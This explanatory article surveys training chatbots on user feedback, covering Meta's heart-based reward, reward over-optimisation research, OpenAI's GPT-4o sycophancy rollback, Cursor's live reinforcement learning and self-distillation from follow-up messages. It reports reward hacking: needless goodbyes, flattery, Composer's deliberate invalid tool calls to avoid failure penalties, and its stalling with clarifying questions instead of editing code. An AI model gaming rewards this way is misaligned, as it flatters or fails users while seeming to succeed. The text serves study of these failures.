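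On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning it would score a random response with a heart higher than a random one without a heart 85% of the time. The two responses usually come from different conversations, so the model may partly be recognising the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts. In Meta's data, these included personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI.

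The responses that scored highest were often emotional, and many were farewells. The reward model could not reliably distinguish factual responses from non-factual ones, so the team expected it to improve only tone and style. It also gave lower scores to refusals, even proper ones, because people rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering unsafe conversations out of the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to correct the bias.

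### Three rewards with different weights

Han and colleagues combined the heart model with two reward models trained on annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Starting from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, they repeatedly generated four responses to a prompt, kept the one with the highest score and trained the policy on it, with a KL penalty. All three versions used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and differed only in the weight on hearts.

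| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts in the live test, relative to baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each reward model scored responses only to its own set of prompts, so a response to one of the heart prompts was scored on how likely it was to receive a heart, but not on helpfulness. The helpfulness reward could restrain the policy on these prompts only indirectly, through training on other prompts.

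### More hearts and more goodbyes

In the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. At baseline, 0.1% of messages received a heart. The moderate version received about 97 more hearts per million messages, and the aggressive version about 280 more. The 95% confidence interval for the relative increase runs from about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user can give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

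Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These figures compare average scores from the helpfulness reward model on a fixed set of prompts, so they don't measure what happened to live users. The percentages also depend on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 10 to every score would leave the ranking of responses unchanged but turn the 16% fall into about 2%. The score differences, 0.07 and 0.25, are easier to interpret. If the scores are still on the scale used in training, a gap of 0.07 means annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%.

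Reading the responses showed that the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in turn after turn, most often when the user's message was unclear. None of these scores had shown this. In one conversation the user typed gibberish several times, and the chatbot kept wishing them well and promising to be there in future. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Responses stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks.

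This happened because users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. A user who gets help with an email might thank the chatbot, receive a friendly goodbye and tap the heart on that last message, though the heart may be meant for the email. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, so the policy learned to say goodbye more often, even when the user didn't want to end the conversation. Responses also ended with questions less often, possibly because a question invites the user to continue.

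However, goodbyes can't account for most of the extra hearts. Even if every message with "bye" earned hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share of messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by only about 2%. The warmer tone probably contributed more, since the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where warmth is part of what people want.

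The measure may also reward short conversations, because it counts hearts per message. Suppose that one conversation in 100 ends with a heart and that conversations average ten responses, so the rate is 0.1%. If the chatbot closes conversations after eight responses and the same number of them end with a heart, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%.

Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, and considered the moderate one a healthy balance. But "bye" had already become almost three times as common in the moderate version, more than half of the total rise. In one of their examples from that version, the chatbot answers a greeting by saying how nice it was to chat and wishing the user a wonderful day.

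### Ten earlier versions of the chatbot

Before using the reward model for training, the team tested it on ten versions of the chatbot not trained to earn hearts. They compared the model's average score for each version on the same 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts when Meta tried that version on users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

Such a test doesn't show what will happen once a policy starts to optimise the score. The ten versions differed for reasons unrelated to hearts, so none of them had been pushed towards responses that the reward model overrated. In this case the reward model still predicted hearts fairly well, even for a chatbot that said goodbye to users who had just started a conversation. The predicted score rose by 18% in the moderate version and 33% in the aggressive one, compared with live increases of 9.7% and 28%.

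Hearts were not a reliable sign of a good conversation. The correlation could not have shown this, because it compared predicted hearts with actual hearts. Han and colleagues advise developers to combine the score with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the score alone mainly captures positive tone.

### Over-optimisation

Training can also fail at an earlier step, when a reward model stops predicting the judgements it learned from. In over-optimisation, further training raises the reward model's score while the true reward falls.

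The standard curves come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring the true reward with human judges would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

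They optimised in two ways: by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, and by reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score was close to

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

Here a reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and b reflects how quickly the reward model's errors overtake the benefit. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses, and falls to zero when d is 4. Larger reward models had a lower b, so developers could optimise against them for longer.

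Gao and colleagues distinguish several reasons why a proxy fails. If its errors are random noise, the highest-scoring responses will owe part of their score to luck, so the true reward will rise less than the score suggests. But under their assumptions about the noise, the true reward would never fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep favouring length after it stops helping. A feature can also accompany quality without causing it. Meta's goodbyes are an example, since a satisfied user's departure can lead to both the goodbye and the heart.

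A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off in these experiments. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports better results for the penalty. When well tuned, it kept the policy close to its starting model, while an alternative that rewards varied output did nothing to keep it there. With the alternative, one model collapsed after moving about as far as larger and smaller models had without immediate harm. A developer therefore can't set one safe distance for every model.

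The 2022 curves left open how far a developer can optimise with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread in true quality between responses, and p the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. The formula resembles the rule for picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, where each further draw adds less than the one before. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the data term, more optimisation cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

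Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the rule about data by training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The best gold score closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That square root grew by only 40% as the data grew 500-fold. Doubling the data justifies adding only about 0.7 to K. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human judges or full policy training.

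*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation but helps less each time.

Gao and colleagues explicitly excluded any mismatch between the labels and what people really want, but that mismatch caused the problem in Meta's case. The true rate of hearts was still rising at the highest weight, so training had not yet reached the point where it falls. More data would have made the reward model better at predicting hearts, including the ones people give to goodbyes.

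### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI met a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

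OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. This early assessment covered several changes made at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data.

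Signals that are harmless when added to a reward one at a time can together make training favour flattery. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest response 1 and a flattering one 0.7, and a new signal adds 0.16 more to the flattering response than to the honest one. The honest response still scores 0.14 higher. A second signal with the same bias also leaves the honest response ahead if the developer tests it alone. With both signals, the flattering response scores 0.02 higher, so training favours it.

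Another explanation, from the newsletter Interconnects, is that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response. A person rating advice about their own business plan has pride at stake, unlike an annotator rating advice about a stranger's plan.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Such tests measured choices between two responses, patterns of use, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the reward. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could block a release. The company gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

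OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even if A/B test results are good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some updates early.

OpenAI has since said less about how it trains on feedback. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company "changed how we use feedback" and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, but does not describe the new method. OpenAI said it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about how long they spent, and that it also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly.

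The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in October 2026 that, by OpenAI's measurements, sycophantic responses in targeted tests had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers. OpenAI had worked on the problem in several ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the new use of feedback.

OpenAI now also uses logged dialogue to test its models. Its system card for GPT-5.5 describes taking recent conversations with the previous model, removing identifying details, and having the new model replace the last response with its own. An automatic labeller then checks the new responses for properties such as disallowed content. This test doesn't depend on whether users liked a response, but it finds only the properties that someone has chosen to check for.

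### Cursor's live training

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on its users' behaviour far more often than Meta or OpenAI did in these cases. It began with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

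0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The policy therefore does best by making a suggestion when p is above 25% and staying silent otherwise. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these changes raised the number of accepted suggestions by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit to programmers was mostly fewer interruptions.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model, runs a set of tests and releases the new version unless it has become much worse. Because the data comes from the version in training or a very recent one, this avoids much of the trouble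 that Jaques and colleagues had with a fixed log.

In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may itself have prevented some complaints. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable these small improvements are.

Cursor also found two hacks. In one, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Suppose that a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the agent has a 30% chance of success. Trying the task earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while an invalid call earns 0 because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

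The other hack looked more like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so Composer could not be penalised for code it didn't write. It began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. A good agent does ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall and changed the reward. In the Tab example, Cursor deliberately gave a reward of 0 for doing nothing because a programmer who gets no suggestion can carry on typing, whereas a user who asks an agent to fix a bug still has the bug if the agent does nothing.

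### Weights, constraints and live tests

Meta's immediate remedy was to try several weights for the reward based on hearts and avoid the highest. Suppose one reward model scores responses for helpfulness and another scores their chance of getting a heart. An ordinary answer scores 6 for helpfulness and 2 for hearts, while a needless goodbye scores 4 and 9. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on hearts, the goodbye has the higher total, 5.5 to 4.8. If the weight on hearts drops to 0.1 and the other stays the same, the answer has the higher total, 4.4 to 3.7. But the right weight depends on the scores, since a goodbye that scored 17 for hearts would still beat the answer at 0.1.

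Han and colleagues suggest that future work could optimize the policy for hearts only among responses that the helpfulness model scores highly. With a minimum score of 5, the needless goodbye would be ruled out however many hearts it might earn. A goodbye to someone who is leaving could still pass because it would be reasonable. The minimum has to apply to each response. If it applied only to average helpfulness, a very helpful answer elsewhere could offset a useless goodbye, so the constraint would work much like a weight.

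A constraint of this kind might also have helped OpenAI by preventing new signals from outweighing the primary reward. But someone has to choose the minimum helpfulness score, and that score is itself a proxy, so the constraint would still allow flattery that annotators fail to notice.

Jackson and colleagues trust live use more. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do will object, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. Their two examples partly support the first point. Cursor caught the clarifying questions because it was tracking how often Composer edited code, and that rate fell as the hack spread. Programmers also find out fairly quickly whether code runs.

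The second point assumes what a developer most needs to establish. A Composer edit with a security flaw could stay in a user's code for months without a complaint, and would count as a success. Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour, too early to reflect faults that take longer to appear. OpenAI's users rated the sycophantic model well in a live test, and Meta's users gave more hearts to the version that said goodbye most often. Live tests are good at exposing hacks that annoy people straight away, but they can reward hacks that people enjoy. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within days of the full release, but by then the model was available across a service with 500 million weekly users.

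Some reward hacks don't show up in any metric the developer tracks. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward used to train its optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward came from OpenAI's own training rather than from user feedback, and it tended to give higher scores to responses containing those words. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins, and the habit also spread to responses without the personality. No evaluation or training metric had revealed the problem. OpenAI began to investigate after users complained that the model was overfamiliar and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to check for those too.

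Developers can look for hidden problems by testing cases in which the reward and the user's interests conflict. OpenAI's alignment blog describes using this approach to test whether a model is working for its grader. A model that adopts a coding style it believes the grader likes may also have inferred that the user likes it, so the test gives the grader and another party, such as the user, opposite preferences. A developer who trains a chatbot on heart reactions could similarly ask it for blunt criticism of a weak business plan and see whether it complies. But someone has to think of the conflict and make the test part of the release process. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time before the GPT-4o update, but their release process did not include a test for it.

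## Learning from what the follow-up says

A heart or a thumbs-down rates a whole response without giving a reason. Suppose a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the assistant replies "YES, water is wet." A thumbs-down might mean that the user disagrees that water is wet or that the answer was too long. If the user instead replies "I said YES or NO only", it is clear that the assistant should have stopped after the first word.

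In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much this extra information helps. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in good answers, for example by reversing a condition in a piece of code, then asked it and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to repair the answers. Complaints that explained the fix raised Gemini's success rate by 9 percentage points over no feedback, and Qwen's by 32. Complaints that only named the problem added 6 and 17 points, and bare remarks such as "Wrong" added 3 and 10. A full explanation therefore helped about three times as much as a bare remark. However, a model wrote these complaints to match the planted errors, whereas real users sometimes complain about good answers.

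### Training on rewritten responses

The simplest way to use the content of a complaint is to have a model rewrite the response in light of it, then train on the rewrite. Liu and colleagues tested whether this works better than writing a new response without the complaint. They used GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than the models in the logs. They gave it only the user's request for one set of responses, and added the original response and the complaint for the other.

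The team then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the new responses to the original requests, using 20,000 conversations for each version. GPT-4 scored the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions written by researchers. WildBench has longer and more complex questions from real users, and the team used 500 of them. The table shows the results of training on WildChat. The benchmarks use different scales, and WildBench scores can be negative.

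| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original responses, polarity only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New responses to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New responses to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Responses rewritten using the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

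Using the complaints gave both models their best scores on MT-Bench. On WildBench, it lowered Vicuna's score by 4.6 points and Mistral's by 19.9 compared with using new responses to the same requests, leaving Vicuna below its starting score. Training on LMSYS-Chat-1M also lowered both models' WildBench scores, and it raised only Vicuna's score on MT-Bench.

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training on requests that had gone badly might help with the easier tasks in MT-Bench but not with the much harder ones in WildBench. Alternatively, training on the rewrites might lead a model to guess at wishes the user hasn't expressed, which makes its answers worse when a request is clear and complete, as many in WildBench are.

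The guessing explanation fits the table better, because the new responses came from the same requests and did far less damage. It also makes sense because the training doesn't show the model the complaint. If a user asks for an email to a landlord and then says "make it shorter", the model learns to answer the original request with a short email, even though that request didn't mention length.

Another possible cause is that the rewrites kept weaknesses of the older models, since GPT-4o-mini was given the old response when it rewrote it but not when it started afresh. A reward model preferred the fresh response in 91% of WildChat cases when it was given only the original request, and still in 56% when it was also given the complaint. The experiment can't separate the effect of the complaint from the effect of the old response.

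Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, got better results from a similar idea. They estimated that in 26.5% of user messages in WildChat, the user tries the same task again and gives some feedback. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct use this feedback to rewrite its own responses, so the original response could not worsen a stronger model's output. For training, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the rewrite as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model for the policy to maximise.

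The model also received a persona, a summary of up to five preferences inferred from the user's earlier messages. In a sample of 5,000 users, 36% seemed to prefer concise responses and 50% expansive ones. With personas, the model can learn from a request like "make it shorter" to write shorter emails for people who like brevity, without shortening them for everyone.

OpenAI's o3 compared the model's responses with ChatGPT's original ones, using a summary of what each user liked. The untrained model won 32.5% of these comparisons. Training on rewrites made without the feedback raised this to 46.3%, and training on rewrites that used the feedback raised it to 52.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the feedback. On AlpacaEval, a standard benchmark with no information about individual users, the feedback made almost no difference (35.2% against 34.7%).

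Jin and colleagues also developed a method for requests without feedback. The model generated 64 responses to each request, and a reward model given the user's persona picked the best and the worst for training. This raised the win rate to 51.3%. For both methods, ten people in a small study preferred the trained model to the untrained one about 73% of the time. Jin and colleagues didn't compare rewrites with and without feedback, so their results don't show how much the feedback contributed.

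The gains also depended heavily on filtering. A reward model rejected rewrites that scored lower than the original, and further rules removed examples that seemed to come from poor prompts. Without this filtering, the gain in the user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. But the filter may also have discarded complaints about faults that the reward model couldn't detect.

A dataset from 1,268 people also gave better results than one of the same size from ten people, which is another reason not to let a few heavy users dominate the log.

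In a separate test on mathematics, simulated users pointed out which step of a solution was wrong without correcting it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users knew where the mistakes were because human annotators had marked them, whereas a student asking for help often can't find the faulty step.

### Comparing probabilities with and without the follow-up

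A language model can often correct itself after seeing a complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues train the model to act as if it had seen the complaint in advance, without writing a new response. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's probabilities. Their method uses self-distillation, in which the model imitates a version of itself that has extra information, in this case the complaint.

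The model goes through the response that the user received and gives a probability to each token, which is a word or part of a word. It does this twice, once with only the earlier conversation in view and once with the follow-up added to the prompt as a message from the future that should guide the answer. The training signal for each token is the log-ratio

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

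Here x is the conversation so far, o is the follow-up, y_i is the i-th token of the response, and y_<i is the part of the response before it. Training makes the token more likely if the value is positive and less likely if it is negative.

For example, the model might give the comma in "YES, water is wet." a probability of 40% without the follow-up and 2% when the follow-up "I said YES or NO only" is included. The signal is log(0.02 / 0.40), or about −3.0, so training makes the comma much less likely, which leaves more probability for the alternatives, including ending the response. If the probability of "YES" rises from 60% to 75%, its signal is log(0.75 / 0.60), or about 0.22, and training makes it slightly more likely. A thumbs-down would normally make both tokens less likely.

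The method needs no reward model and no classifier to decide whether a message is a complaint. In one of the team's examples, a user gets a draft email and then asks "What is 27\*4?" The follow-up barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 responses and follow-ups from 14,000 conversations. One run used WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat filtered for signs of feedback, and another used a random sample from WildChat.

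| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Filtered conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Unfiltered conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

Training on filtered conversations improved every score. Training on unfiltered ones gave smaller gains on three tests, but lowered scores by 0.6 points on maths and coding and by 0.1 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval from the filtered data but lost 1.2 points on maths and coding. The researchers think the method works best when a model is good at interpreting follow-ups.

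These changes are modest, and the tables give no margins of error. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so a gain of 1.1 points is about six more prompts answered correctly. The gain is still useful evidence because a program, rather than a language model, checks whether the answers follow the instructions.

The improvement didn't come from copying the logged responses. When the team trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those responses, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. But they didn't test how much of the gain depended on what each user wrote, which they could have done by training a model on follow-ups taken from other conversations.

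They also tested whether a model could adapt to one person. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons. When the user's preferences reversed, the model's answers changed to match. The simulated user had instructions to comment only on those preferences, so its messages were far more consistent than a real person's would be. The model that played the user also judged the answers.

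### Where the token signals go wrong

The log-ratio can exaggerate small changes in probability. Suppose a follow-up raises the right token's probability from 50% to 80% and a wrong token's from 0.1% to 1%. The right token gains far more probability, but its log-ratio is only 0.47, compared with 2.3 for the wrong one. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that such differences can make a model prefer the wrong token even when the feedback supports the right one. A policy that learns from its own responses would rarely produce the wrong token in this example, which limits the damage.

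The signal also depends on how closely the feedback tracks the response. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on maths problems with different kinds of feedback. Its average accuracy reached 35.8% with step-by-step critiques of its own attempts, 30.6% with a correct reference solution, and 19.7% with a reward that only marked the answer right or wrong. The test had only 30 problems, but the token-level signals suggest a reason for the difference. The critiques mainly penalised the text around the error, while the reference solution also penalised correct steps that it worded differently.

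Even approval could have this effect. When a critique only marked a step as correct, without repeating it, the signals for that step turned slightly negative. Users usually praise an answer in the same way, writing "great, thanks" without repeating it. But Kara and Ersoy used another model's critiques of mathematics, so it is uncertain whether praise in a chat has the same effect.

Some signals reward the wrong part of a response. In *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that in one programming answer, stock phrases such as "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much reward as the choice of algorithm. To correct this, they check how likely each token would be if the same response and feedback followed an unrelated question, and reduce the reward for tokens that remain likely, because those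 tokens have little to do with the question.

A model may also start to behave as if it still had the extra information. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) describes models that learned from reference solutions and later referred to a "reference solution" that wasn't in the prompt. They did this increasingly often over 100 training steps, while their accuracy peaked within the first 20 and then fell. A chatbot trained on follow-ups could answer a first request with "Here is the shorter version", even though the user hadn't asked for one.

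### Does the method maximise the user's hidden reward?

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that, under idealised assumptions, their method implicitly maximises the reward that a user has in mind but never states. If this were true, it would get round much of the difficulty of inferring wants from behaviour. Their appendix makes three main assumptions:

- Users choose follow-ups according to a version of the Boltzmann model. The probability of a follow-up is its usual probability, multiplied by exp(r(x, y, o)) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r(x, y, o) is the reward the user expects from continuing the conversation in that way.
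- The reward for a response, r(x, y), is the average of r(x, y, o) over the follow-ups the user might send.
- After reading a follow-up, the model updates by Bayes' rule. A response becomes more likely if the user would have been especially likely to send that follow-up after it.

Real users don't always send the message that would get them the best continuation. Those interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) often gave feedback too vague to act on, and one said that "explaining why [a response is wrong] is hard". Several said they restarted conversations that had gone badly. The model in the appendix doesn't account for users who leave without replying, as most users in LMSYS-Chat-1M did after one message.

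The second assumption fails when the value of a response depends on what happens outside the conversation. An email to a landlord is valuable if it gets the boiler repaired, whatever the user types next. Users may also thank the assistant for a wrong answer they can't check.

The method assumes that the model follows Bayes' rule, but it works for complaints, which make up most of the feedback, because the model doesn't. Suppose the model is equally likely to answer "YES" and "YES, water is wet", and users complain "I said YES or NO only" after half of the long answers but never after the short one. By Bayes' rule, a complaint raises the probability that the answer was the long one from 50% to 100%, and training on that change would reinforce the fault. In practice, the method makes the long answer less likely, because the prompt tells the model to use the message as guidance.

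Even if all three assumptions held, the conclusion would be weaker than it sounds. The average signal for a response would be

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where Z is the average of exp(r(x, y, o)) over the follow-ups that users usually send. The researchers describe this as the user's reward up to a normalisation term. But Z depends on the response, so subtracting its logarithm can change which response scores higher.

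Suppose users are normally as likely to thank the assistant as to complain. Response A is worth 3 to the user whichever message follows, so its average reward and log Z are both 3, and the signal, which is the difference between them, is 0. Response B is worth 1 if thanks follow and −1 if a complaint follows. Under the Boltzmann model, users then send thanks 88% of the time, which makes the average reward 0.76. Log Z is 0.43, so the signal is 0.33. Training would favour B, although users value A about four times as much.

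The signal measures how much a response changes what users are likely to write next. Shen and colleagues reach a similar result for self-distillation in general, showing that under a Bayesian reading the log-ratios add up to a measure of how much the response helps to predict the feedback. A response that reliably provoked one particular complaint would therefore score well. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer their argument as an interpretation and call its assumptions idealised, so the method's improved benchmark scores are a better reason to use it.

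### Which feedback should change the model

Even when a method learns from what a follow-up says, it is unclear how widely the lesson should apply. In another of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a more formal version of a work email, and words such as "Hey" and "Just" receive strongly negative signals. The researchers expect the model to write more formally in later work emails. That would suit this user, but another user may be writing to a close colleague and want a casual tone.

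One message can also contain several lessons. Someone might reply to the boiler email with "It broke on Tuesday, not Monday. Make it shorter. And what should I cook tonight?" Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split such messages into parts and ask whether every good answer to the original request would have to satisfy each one. If the user had already said Tuesday, the correction is a fix and should change the model's default behaviour. "Make it shorter" is an optional refinement, unless the request had set a length. The question about dinner isn't feedback on the email.

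The system trains one small add-on to the model on fixes and another on refinements. The second add-on uses the request and the new response to determine whether a refinement is needed. This is more careful than a single update from the whole message, but the system still has to predict from the request alone whether a particular user would like, for example, a shorter email.

*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) handles personal tastes by keeping a list of hypotheses about each user. The model gets the list both with and without the follow-up, so it can learn how to act on "this user prefers short emails" instead of learning that emails should be short. This works only for users who stay long enough for the system to form useful hypotheses.

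Some feedback should not change the model. If a user responds to a refusal with "stop lecturing me and answer", a model with this message in its prompt may give the refusal a lower probability, and self-distillation would then train it to refuse less. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals", and that people could use personalisation to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over time. They suggest that the prompt containing the follow-up could also include principles for interpreting it. Jin and colleagues similarly told their model to keep its rewrites safe even if the user suggested otherwise. Such an instruction protects the training data only if the model follows it when a user pushes against it.

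### Noisy feedback or unreliable judges

Liu and colleagues concluded from their mixed results that users' feedback is a noisy learning signal. In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues disputed this, arguing that the feedback is useful but that the usual tests fail to detect its benefits.

Researchers took 1,000 complaints from real conversations, keeping only those that seemed to hold a lesson for other users. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B each revised the original responses with and without the complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro then read the complaint and judged whether each revision had addressed it. With the complaint, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rose from 70% to 89% and Qwen3-8B's from 26% to 53%.

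The same judge model then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, as in many standard tests. It preferred the one written without feedback in 55% of cases for the larger model and 52% for the smaller one. In some cases, only the revision written with feedback had solved the problem. The judge chose that revision in just 34% of the 215 such cases for the larger model and 54% of the 274 for the smaller one.

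Don-Yehiya and colleagues think judges favor style. Revisions made without feedback more often improved tone or formatting, while those made with feedback more often corrected the content. Judges also seem to miss errors they couldn't have fixed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged repairs of planted errors, it was right 88% of the time on questions where it could fix the error unaided, but 72% where it had needed feedback.

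The evidence from real users has a serious weakness. To check the verdicts on whether a revision had dealt with the complaint, the researchers compared a sample with human annotations. Agreement was high for planted errors (kappa 0.81) but low for real complaints (0.24). Kappa can be low even when most verdicts match, if nearly all of them fall into one category, so this figure doesn't give an error rate. But the rise from 70% to 89% depends on these verdicts, and so does the choice of the 215 cases in which the judge supposedly made a mistake. In some of those cases, the "corrected" answer may not have been better.

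The two tests also measure different things. A revision written with the complaint in view has an obvious advantage when the judge checks whether it dealt with the complaint. A judge that sees only the original request could reasonably decide that the other answer serves it better. The planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers knew what was wrong. In that test, the judge chose the corrected answer in 55% of the relevant cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. These results are good evidence that judges overlook some corrections, but they suggest a smaller failure than the 34% does.

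Unreliable judges could explain part of Liu and colleagues' results. GPT-4 scored both of their benchmarks, and it may have missed more improvements on the harder questions in WildBench. But the reward model in their direct comparisons slightly preferred fresh responses even when it could see the complaint. Liu and colleagues also trained on all kinds of negative feedback, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues first removed about half of it as irrelevant to other users. Both teams could be right if raw feedback is noisy but useful after filtering. Jin and colleagues' large gain from filtering fits this.

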